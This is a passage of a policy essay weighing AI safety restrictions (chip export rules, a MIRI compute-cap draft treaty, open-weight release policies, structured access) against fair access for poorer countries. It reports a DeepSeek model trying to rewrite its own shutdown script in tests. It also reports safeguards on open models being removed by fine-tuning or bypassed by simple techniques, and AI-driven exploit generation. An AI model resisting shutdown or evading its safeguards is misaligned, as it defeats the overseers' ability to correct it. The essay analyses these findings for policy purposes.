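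BIS set a limit on processing power for each country, which for a typical middle-tier country was worth about 50,000 H100s through the end of 2027. No country in Africa would have come near that limit if Gitau's estimate is even roughly right. It mattered to larger countries with AI ambitions, such as India, whose public pool alone would have used up most of it. For the poorest countries outside the embargoed group, the rule would have meant paperwork and lower status rather than fewer chips.

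In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule that set the caps. BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and until then exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

The rule that replaced it came out on 16 November 2026, as President Trump set off to meet Xi Jinping in China, and took effect three days later. Chinese companies had been training models on advanced chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from avoiding the limits on physical shipments by renting chips in third countries.

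One part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. That is about 758 H100s, at 15,824 units each. The limit is the same for companies from Sudan and China, but it is unlikely to affect anyone in Sudan, because 758 H100s running all year would supply more than two and a half times the hours of chip time that Gitau thinks all of Africa needs.

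The other part does more damage to poorer countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and Singapore. Singapore is rich, but the other four are middle-income countries trying to attract data centres. BIS cites the risk that chips will be diverted. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says the rule doesn't explain why Brazil is on the list, and suggests that the most likely reason is a project at the port of Pecém.

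The rule exempts recipients with headquarters or a parent company in the United States from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipment. If Microsoft and a Thai company installed identical chips in Bangkok, only the Thai company's supplier would need a licence. An unnamed industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects this to help Amazon, Microsoft and Google against local operators. The source expects Thai operators to pay more, wait longer for chips and lose some Chinese customers, which would leave part of their capacity unsold. It expects ordinary cloud services that don't use advanced AI chips to be unaffected. These are forecasts from an interested party.

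Not all of this burden can be attributed to preventing catastrophe. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a larger effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use for military and civilian AI. Some writers who put catastrophic risk first support that effort, including Hendrycks and colleagues, who want chip licensing to protect against terrorists. But BIS's announcement does not mention engineered pandemics or loss of control, and a Thai data centre is no more likely than an American one to cause either.

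Smugglers also evade the controls. Scher and colleagues think they have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is 350 times the number of chips that would meet Africa's needs as Gitau estimates them. Restrictions least affect buyers who can pay smugglers' higher prices, and few African universities can.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

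A cap on everyone's training runs would at least apply to rich and poor countries alike. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft treaty, modelled partly on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation, have written a far more detailed draft. It is strict because MIRI expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction.

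Under the draft, governments would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The limit for further training of existing models, such as adapting them to new tasks, would be 10²³ FLOP. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely, but they would have to house any cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

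At 4×10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the thresholds in the draft and in existing law compare with African needs as follows.

| Threshold | Training compute | H100s running for a year | Share of 2.5 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: approval needed | 10²² | under 1 | 0.3% |
| MIRI draft: ban on further training of existing models | 10²³ | 8 | 3% |
| MIRI draft: ban on new models | 10²⁴ | 79 | 28% |
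| EU: strictest duties | 10²⁵ | 790 | 280% |
| California: frontier duties | 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 2,800% |

If Gitau's estimate is right, Africa could not yet reach the EU and California figures, even if it put all its compute for a year into one model. But a government or university could exceed the MIRI limits, because passing 10²⁴ would take 79 chips, which would cost about $2.5 million.

The limit on adapting existing models may matter more, because most countries would build their own AI that way. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations (FLOP) per model parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. Suppose researchers in Lagos take an open model with 70 billion parameters and train it on 10 billion tokens of Nigerian text. They would use 4.2×10²¹ FLOP and would not need permission. With 100 billion tokens they would need approval from Washington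 and Beijing, and with 300 billion they would break the ban. Few African languages have that much digital text, so the limits would not affect most translation and language projects. They would be more of an obstacle to a country that wanted its own capable general-purpose model.

Countries that have never reached the caps would still benefit from joining. By default, officials would approve chip sales to members and refuse sales to anyone else. The draft allows research on medicine, climate and other specific uses, and its technical body could exempt safe projects from the caps. The members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would pay the regular budget. If MIRI is right about extinction, people in poor countries would gain as much as anyone from preventing it.

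But no article obliges anyone to give poorer countries chips or money. An appendix mentions "pooled resource mechanisms" as an early step towards the agreement without saying who would pay. Only the Executive Council could amend the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that authority would rest with a council "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of those two countries. Exports of chip-making equipment would need both countries' consent, so India could not equip an advanced chip factory if either objected. A country that left would have to give up or disable its large clusters.

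The caps would also preserve the current leaders' advantage. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The owners of these models could keep using them, while nobody else could train an equivalent from scratch. However, the leaders would stop pulling further ahead, and anyone could still run the models that are open.

Poorer countries might have little power to demand better terms. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement could work without every country, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. If so, those members would have little reason to pay countries without chips to join.

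### What happens as algorithms improve

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.7×10²⁴ in three years, which is roughly the compute that Gitau says Africa needs in a year. Progress may be much faster for developers catching up with what others have already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, suggests that the yearly improvement for them might be sixtyfold, in which case the same fall would take about ten months.

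If regulators left the thresholds where they are, developers in poorer countries could do more each year without crossing them, but so could everyone else, including people with bad intentions. If regulators lowered the thresholds to keep the same capabilities under control, a limit that binds only a few giant companies today would reach universities and start-ups within a few years. With a threefold improvement a year, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall to less than one chip after three years. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring people's own computers would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

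MIRI proposes restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more efficient. This would keep the compute thresholds stable, but it conflicts with one of the main hopes of equity-first writers. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants "frugal" models because they need few chips, and better training methods help most when people can't buy more hardware. The exception for specific applications would protect a frugal model that diagnoses malaria, but probably not a method for training a frontier model on a hundredth of the compute, which is the discovery MIRI fears.

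### Public and pooled compute

Governments can provide computing power domestically by buying chips or renting them from private companies, deciding who qualifies, and offering time on them free or below the market price. India's programme is the leading example among poorer countries. If all 38,000 of its GPUs matched an H100 and worked on nothing else, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 76 days. But the government intends the pool for many users rather than one giant model. US states are trying the same approach on a smaller scale, as with California's planned CalCompute.

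Countries whose demand is too small to fill a data centre could pool it. A working group chaired by India, Kenya and Egypt at the New Delhi summit proposed a platform called Maitri, on which members would share compute, data and models. Joining would be voluntary and non-binding, so the proposal doesn't yet commit anyone to provide chips. At the same summit, Shaun Seow, who heads the Philanthropy Asia Alliance, suggested a simpler form of pooling, in which buyers combine their orders to get a better price from cloud companies.

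Seow also warned that delays of 50–100 milliseconds make it impractical for countries as far apart as India and Indonesia to share compute. Such delays are a serious problem when chips in both countries have to work on one task together, but they hardly matter to a researcher who submits a job in the evening and collects the results the next morning. Laws that require data to stay in the country are harder to work around than the delays.

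The most ambitious idea is the "CERN for AI" that the Southern coalitions want. At CERN, member states pay according to their national income, build equipment that none of them could afford alone, and let scientists from many countries apply to use it.

Some people who worry about catastrophe also favour a joint project, but their aim is to bring the most dangerous development under shared control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* bases its proposal on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The proposed members are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Most of Africa and Latin America would not qualify on those grounds. Such a project could reduce racing between its members but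 still leave poorer countries as customers.

A single project could serve both goals if it separated access to computing power from control of frontier AI development. Researchers from any member country could use most of its chips for medicine, agriculture or local languages, while a smaller group approved the largest training runs. The hard part would be deciding who sits in that group.

### Idle chips, power and debt

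Even some people who want wider access have doubts about building data centres in poorer countries. Martin Tisné, who founded the public-interest AI partnership Current AI, warned in New Delhi of "white elephant" data centres that stand idle because nobody nearby has suitable data, models or skills. At about $31,000 over a five-year life, an H100 chip costs 71 cents per hour of use if it runs all the time and $3.57 if it runs a fifth of the time, before electricity and staff. Tisné would rather put more money into open-source software, much of which relies on volunteers, and into ways of sharing data without exposing private information.

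Electricity is a problem too. Gitau's research ranks Nigeria highest in Africa for compute demand, but the country's power supply and institutions make it a risky place to invest. The 285 H100s in Gitau's estimate would draw only about 200 kilowatts, so reliability is a bigger problem than quantity. A national data centre with 16,000 H100s, however, would need 11 megawatts for the chips alone. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, questioned whether developing countries should put compute ahead of energy for their people.

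Borrowing makes the risk worse, because AI chips typically last only a few years. Suppose a government borrows $500 million at 8% over ten years to buy those 16,000 chips. It pays about $75 million a year, and when the chips are obsolete after five years it still owes nearly $300 million. It must then either borrow again to replace them or keep paying for outdated equipment. A poor country that isn't sure of its demand would do better to rent, or to seek donated chip-hours. Gitau described negotiations with the UN Development Programme in Italy for 1.5 million donated chip-hours, which would cover 60% of Africa's stated need. Renting does leave a country dependent on foreign suppliers, who can raise prices or cut off access.

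### Which restrictions conflict with equity

Thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP currently place almost no burden on poorer countries. They impose duties on developers with thousands of chips, and people everywhere benefit if those developers find dangerous flaws before release. The main danger is that regulators will lower the thresholds as algorithms improve without considering who they would then cover. Checks on large cloud customers are a minor burden, which governments could reduce by exempting small rentals and helping local operators pay for the checks.

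Export controls that depend on nationality conflict with equity, and the November 2026 rule is a clear case because it favours American companies in other countries. BIS could avoid much of that conflict by exempting any operator that meets the same standards for security and customer checks, wherever its headquarters are. A well-run Thai data centre should qualify as easily as an American one if the aim is to keep chips from being diverted. If the rule is also meant to protect American firms' market share, the conflict comes from commercial interests rather than safety.

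The two goals are hardest to reconcile in the MIRI draft. Its cap on new models would restrict the United States and China far more than Kenya, which has no frontier developers to shut down. But its limits on efficiency research and its concentration of votes would hurt countries that hope to catch up, and without the research limits the cap would soon stop working. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility can reasonably accept that harm, but would still have to explain why the countries that keep the most powerful models should owe the others nothing in return.

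Most of the gap would remain even if governments lifted all of these restrictions. Thai and Brazilian data centres would get chips sooner, but most African universities would still be unable to pay for them.

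## Open weights and controlled access

A developer who downloads a trained model avoids the cost of training, the largest expense in AI. The Lagos researchers in the earlier example would need about 2,900 hours on one H100 chip to adapt an open model to 10 billion tokens of Nigerian text. At the hourly chip costs worked out earlier, this would cost $2,000 to $10,000 before electricity and staff, while training a leading model from scratch costs perhaps a billion dollars. Many universities, small firms and poor countries can therefore adapt and keep a capable model only if it is open.

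When a company publishes a model's weights, criminals can download them too. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can watch for abuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these controls when it publishes the weights, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, which specialises in AI safety, and at Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

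The safeguards inside a model do not last long either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small number of harmful examples can undo that training. Researchers have also tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. According to Tse and colleagues, others defeated the leading methods by fine-tuning the models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

These properties make open weights the hardest case for anyone who wants both fair distribution and protection from catastrophic risk. If a chip rule proves unfair or too lax, governments and regulators can change it the following year. But publishing a model's weights makes the model available to universities and an uncensored copy available to criminals, and no later decision can cut off the criminals while preserving the universities' access.

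### What African developers do with open models

In Uganda, developers built Sunflower, a language model for several languages, on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3, but switched to Google's open Gemma models for newer work. Munga (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the switch in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less compute to run. They fit on phones, and developers can train them for speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. Munga concludes that African developers choose models for affordability, access and agency rather than out of loyalty to China or the United States.

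Closed models serve these purposes less well. Their owners charge for each use, decide how much customers can adapt them, and can retire versions that customers' products depend on. A clinic with a poor internet connection cannot rely on a server abroad, and may not be allowed to send patients' records to one. A company in San Francisco has little commercial reason to improve its model's performance in Luganda.

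Writing for the digital-rights group Access Now, Giandana Gigena (2026) makes a broader political argument in *Openness in AI development* that openness can give people more agency over AI and is a path to long-term independence. This is close to the "development sovereignty" that the Southern coalitions demanded in July. On this view, a country should have more than cheap access to AI. It should also be able to inspect the AI it uses, change it and keep using it after a quarrel with the supplier.

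Many developers have built on open models. Munga reports that developers have published more than 150,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen, and 83,000 derived from Google's models. These totals are worldwide and don't show how many of the models anyone uses. The Ugandan example is better evidence of what openness can do for a poor country, though it is only one example.

### What openness leaves unequal

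A model that is free to download can still be expensive to run. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 of them, which cost about $400,000. Most African universities would have to rent those chips, which is why the Southern coalitions want public compute as well as open models. Small models avoid this expense but are less capable.

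*Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) favours adopting open models, but points out that access alone does not give users the knowledge to steer a model, the ability to replace it or grounds for trusting it. Most developers of open-weight models also withhold their training data and code. A health ministry can download such a model and still be unable to find out why it gives bad advice about malaria.

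Open weights also shift safety work to the people least equipped to do it. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, so a developer in Kampala who adapts a model to Luganda might make it less safe without noticing. If the original developer later fixes a flaw, the developer in Kampala still has to install the fix, whereas a closed provider can fix its model for every customer at once.

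Open models don't end dependence either. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that a Europe that adopts Chinese open models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The new dependency is milder, because nobody can take back a copy that is already on a Ugandan server. But that copy will be out of date within a year or two, and somebody has to choose to publish the next one. Beijing issued draft export controls in October 2026. If the final rules covered model weights, Chinese companies might need permission to publish their best models, and many developers in the South would have to find other models.

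The cost of running large models helps security because it keeps out poorly funded attackers, though it also keeps out poorly funded universities. For this reason, Tse and colleagues think the misuse of frontier open models will be concentrated among well-resourced actors. They add that this barrier can fail, because a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and republish it for people who could not have done the work themselves.

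These objections weaken the claim that openness redistributes power by itself, but they do not support restriction, because someone who has a model and no chips is still a little better off than someone who has neither. The objections instead support adding public compute, training and shared testing to open models.

### Marginal risk, then and now

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that analysts should judge the release of an open model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. An analyst should first describe a specific threat, then establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. Only then should the analyst ask what open models add and how easily defenders could adapt. They found that the research at the time was insufficient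 to establish the marginal risk.

That correction was useful because critics had sometimes shown that an open model could write a convincing scam email, without asking whether scammers already had convincing emails. For models as weak as those of early 2024, it was often sensible to presume that a release changed little.

For cyberattacks, that presumption no longer holds. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes for the Firefox browser shortly before users receive them. GLM-5.3 worked out from those fixes how to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. If a user merely visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each version took up to 48 hours and about $1,000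 of compute, after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments.

The same method failed against Google Chrome, even after the researchers spent about $100,000. The most recent attacks relied on an unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed. The experiment shows an open model doing work that had required either real expertise or special access to a closed model, but given these limits, it doesn't show that anyone with $1,000 can break into anything.

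*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never got past Claude's. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and would profit from restrictions on a free competitor. But Ament and colleagues, who don't sell models, met no refusals from any company that hosted GLM-5.3. People who download the weights can remove the safeguards altogether, so the percentages hardly matter in their case.

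Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could already build sophisticated attacks in April 2026, so GLM-5.3 added little to what AI could do. It added much more to what criminals could do, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. The second comparison is the right one for judging a release, because marginal risk should be measured against the tools criminals already have.

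Comparing each release only with the one before also hides cumulative harm. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly damage from cybercrime by 5%. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changed little, yet after ten releases the damage is 63% higher. Tse and colleagues recognise this and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. But no single developer is responsible for the total, and a company that holds back alone mostly loses users to the others.

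### The shrinking lead of closed models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking abilities since 2023, and the best closed models have always led the best open ones. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put the lead at four to seven months. The lead had been six to ten months over open models released between January and September 2025.

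The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, the open GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. An attack on one of these networks, which has about 20 computers, takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no human defenders, so the results show what a model can do to a neglected system, not to a well-defended one such as a bank's.

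Later estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a different index and estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. For general ability, Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026.

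Even if open models stay a fixed few months behind the best closed models, the danger they pose can grow, because they improve as quickly as the closed models do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two newest models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If the lag holds, someone will publish an open model that can do the same by about the middle of 2027.

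The figures apply only to cyberattacks. AISI warns against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities, and a similar lag in biology would mean something quite different.

### What a few months are worth to a hospital

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before an open model gives everyone the same abilities. How much this helps an organisation depends on how fast it installs the repairs, which depends largely on how much it can spend.

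Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find a software flaw, and the software's maker ships a fix two months after the model's release. Organisations install updates at regular intervals, and each is at a random point in its cycle. The table gives the share of organisations that would still be unprotected when an open model able to find the flaw is released.

| How often the organisation updates | 10-month lag | 7-month lag | 4-month lag |
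|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every six months | 0% | 17% | 67% |
| Every year | 33% | 58% | 83% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. A bank that updates every month is unaffected when the lag falls from ten months to four. Among hospitals that update twice a year, the same change raises the exposed share from zero to two-thirds. A shorter lag therefore does the most harm to organisations that update slowly, and many of the slowest are public bodies in poor countries with old equipment and no security staff.

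Ament and colleagues show that this problem is worse than it first appears, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Once open models can use that information within two days, each fix protects organisations that install it immediately but endangers the rest. An organisation that updates every six months waits three months on average to install a fix, and it is exposed for nearly all of that time. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers release fixes faster and keep them private until release. This would help ordinary Firefox users a great deal but would help the hospital less.

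Cheap open models also help defenders who have little money. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. A hospital network with $1,000 to spend could run 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 with V4-Pro. It could also run V4-Pro on its own machines and keep its weaknesses private. Attackers get the same low price, but they could often afford the more expensive model.

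Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind. Hugging Face employs some of the world's best AI engineers, so its success is weak evidence that a district hospital could defend itself the same way. The case is also awkward for critics of openness, because the attacking agents belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed.

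### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers of open models, published a policy on 3 December 2026 that tries to keep most releases open while holding back the most dangerous. The policy requires separate approvals for offering a model on DeepSeek's own servers and for publishing its weights, two decisions that developers often combine.

The company compares each unreleased model with the strongest open model and the leading closed models separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model with mediocre overall scores can therefore be placed in the highest tier for one kind of danger. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe the tiers as follows.

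| Tier | Ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines" for unacceptable harm, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Written evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

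TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that before any open release, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters that protect its online service. This is the right test because the filters stay on DeepSeek's servers when the weights are released. About a week before the policy came out, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with filters and 40% without. Concordia's framework with Z.AI leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. A single result about one model doesn't overturn that judgment, but it is a reason to reconsider it.

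The main weakness is that the tiers are relative. Suppose DeepSeek has an unreleased model that is slightly better at cyberattacks than any open model, which puts it in L2. If a rival then releases a stronger open model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the extra checks, although it is as capable as before. On a strict view of marginal risk that is correct, because a more dangerous model is already public. But it means that the least careful developer sets the baseline for everyone. The L3 threshold also rises whenever closed models improve. Since open models usually trail closed ones by some months, few will reach L3, so most of the policy's value depends on how seriously DeepSeek takes the analysis for L2.

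Outsiders will find it hard to check how DeepSeek judges the risks of its models, because it relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits. ChinaTechNews reports that the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins, although it will summarise the risks and its reasons in documents released with each model. DeepSeek's committee has at least seven members, from departments such as security, law and product, and the company may invite outside experts. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, doubts whether companies will keep such voluntary commitments when they conflict with commercial interests. The policy gives no say to the developers in Kampala or São Paulo who build on the models. If DeepSeek withholds the weights of its best models, these developers will have to use those models on its servers instead of their own, and send it their data.

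### The industry letter

American companies have asked their government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, help start-ups and researchers get compute, and pay for shared datasets and testing tools. The requests appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and signed by more than 250 organisations. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall them and modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that relying on a few closed models would create a few points at which everything could fail.

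Many of the letter's signatories would make money from open models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell the chips that the models run on, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent those chips out. Meta and Mistral publish open models, while firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI charge to host models published by others. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst own shares in companies that would rather not pay the prices of frontier models. OpenAI also signed, although it makes its money mainly from closed models. The letter doesn't oblige anyone to publish anything, so OpenAI gave up little by signing. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, has the opposite financial interest.

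These interests justify checking the arguments but not dismissing them. The argument about single points of failure is sound, and it resembles the earlier example of ten countries that all depend on the same security software. Calling a restriction "premature" is less convincing, because the signatories don't say what evidence would justify one. Someone who read the letter in July could not tell from it whether the Firefox experiment in October should change anything.

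The letter promises lower prices and more control to American factories, farms and hospitals, and lists "driving innovation overseas" among the dangers of restriction, so it is not mainly about fairness between countries either. Poor countries would still benefit, because weights published for American users can also be downloaded in Kenya. But that benefit is incidental and would end if the companies' interests changed.

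The letter also defends *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. This is one of the cheapest ways for a small developer to catch up, so restricting it would harm equity. But distillation probably also shortens the lag that slow defenders depend on. The signatories suggest using targeted laws and contracts against unlawful copying, which seems reasonable but won't stop a determined copier in another country.

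A related dispute is about where open models come from. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* objects to companies that want Washington to shut the global open-source ecosystem out of the US market, and recommends labelling and evaluating open models instead. An American ban on Chinese models would do little to stop criminals, who can download them anyway. It would mainly affect law-abiding users, who would have to buy something more expensive.

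### Delay, filtering and smaller models

Perhaps the simplest compromise is to delay releasing the weights. A company could first offer a model on its servers, watch how people misuse it, and warn the makers of vulnerable software, then release the weights after six months if nothing alarming had happened.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Security partners tested it first under controlled conditions, then more users got access, and Z.AI released the weights last. Tse and colleagues, three of whose contributors work for Z.AI, present the release as an example of good practice. Fasano and colleagues, who work at a rival company, say that Z.AI released the model "without meaningful safeguards". The two accounts are compatible, because a staged release controls who gets a model first but, once the weights are out, offers no protection beyond what defenders prepared during the earlier stages.

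A delay does little harm to many equity goals. The Sunflower developers chose small, cheap models over the most powerful ones, and a translation tool built on a six-month-old model still works well. A software company in Nairobi that competes with one in San Francisco would suffer more, because it would always be six months behind. A delay also works only if other developers adopt it too. If five companies wait and a sixth doesn't, the five lose customers and defenders get no extra time.

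Advance notice would help much less against engineered pandemics. A software maker can fix a flaw in weeks and distribute the fix worldwide in a day. Vaccines, disease surveillance and screening of DNA orders take years to build, so six months' notice of a dangerous biological capability would leave most countries about as vulnerable as before. For biological risks, the better compromise may be to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

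Tse and colleagues count filtering training data among the most durable defences for open models, because an attacker can't recover hazardous knowledge that a model was never trained on. In the studies they cite, filtered models resisted malicious fine-tuning far better than models whose developers added safeguards after training, and did no worse at unrelated tasks. However, a user can still give the model the missing documents, and researchers don't yet know exactly which texts produce which abilities. Filtering suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a model can help in a rural clinic without expert virology, while finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing it.

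This suggests a rough division. Small models, and large ones without dangerous knowledge, should stay open, because they provide most of what developers like Sunflower's want and add little risk. Only a few of the most capable models need to be delayed or kept closed, in areas where their abilities are dangerous. Tse and colleagues also recommend a lighter touch for releases well below the frontier. The division will move as training methods improve, because a small model in 2028 may be able to do what only the largest could in 2026.

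### Structured access and the question of who is trusted

A company that decides not to publish a model can still offer *structured access*, which means letting people use the model through the company's servers, under conditions on who may use it and for what. The most important recent example is Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave chosen security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 rather than release it to the public. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

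Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The participants' head start lasted about four months, until Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. In June, Uren (2026) had already argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models made limiting access pointless. That was premature. According to Aspen Digital, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open model released in July, was still well below the newest closed models. The restriction did expire, as Uren expected, but the vulnerabilities were worth finding even though access was limited for only a few months.

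Anthropic describes the people it admitted as "trusted cyber defenders". This description gives outsiders no clear criterion for applying or appealing, and it leaves the choice to the company. A company in California can also recognise "critical software" more easily when the whole world uses it, as with an operating system, a browser or a cloud service. The patient database of Malawi's health ministry is critical to Malawi but is unlikely to appear on a global list.

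Countries outside such a programme still benefit when the maker of a widely used program repairs a flaw. Hospitals in Malawi receive the same update as hospitals in Boston, provided they install it. But these countries can't examine their own systems with the model, and they have to take the company's word for how dangerous it is. The UK was able to test OpenAI's newest models with their cyber safeguards switched off because it has an institute that can run such tests and OpenAI cooperated. Governments with neither an institute nor a company's cooperation depend on what the British and American governments publish.

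Including more of them would not cost much. AISI paid about $85 for one long run of a closed model against a simulated network. A thousand such runs for a national cybersecurity team in each of Africa's 54 countries would cost about $4.6 million, or 0.15% of the $3 billion fund that Guterres proposed. The newest models are probably more expensive, and each team would need people who can use the results, but the cost of the model is clearly not the main obstacle.

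Deciding whom to trust is harder, because a team that can find flaws in a hospital's computers can also find them in a journalist's phone, and some of the governments that would apply have used spyware against their critics. Admitting every country equally would therefore hurt some of the people equity-first writers most want to protect. A fairer programme would admit institutions rather than countries, and would sometimes accept a Kenyan university while excluding an American agency. It could publish its conditions, reserve places for hospitals, universities and maintainers of local software, keep records of use, and let an independent body hear complaints from those it turns away.

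Even a fair programme of this kind would not replace open weights, because its users would still depend on the developer. One way to reduce that dependence is a controlled download, in which approved institutions get a copy of the weights under contract. But a single leak would have the same effect as publication. If each licensee has a 1% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10% with ten licensees and 63% with a hundred. Controlled downloads are therefore workable for a few regional centres that each serve many users, but giving a copy to every university that wants one would be too risky.

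## Concentration of power

Keeping the most capable models on their developers' servers, or in a few licensed centres, makes them harder to steal, but it also leaves a small number of people in control of them. Equity-first and catastrophe-first writers both object to concentrated power, but they mostly have different dangers in mind. Equity-first writers usually worry about a company that people depend on too much to leave, while catastrophe-first writers are more likely to worry about a president who can use AI in place of soldiers, or a society that can run without people.

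Surveys can hide the difference between concentrated power and unfair distribution. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". One comment in the study describes a scenario in which three large companies sell their data to a government, which uses it for surveillance. Another is a warning that the Global South will fall behind because countries with more AI can react much faster. Limits on what governments may buy would help with the surveillance but would not help the Global South.

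### Dependence on a few companies

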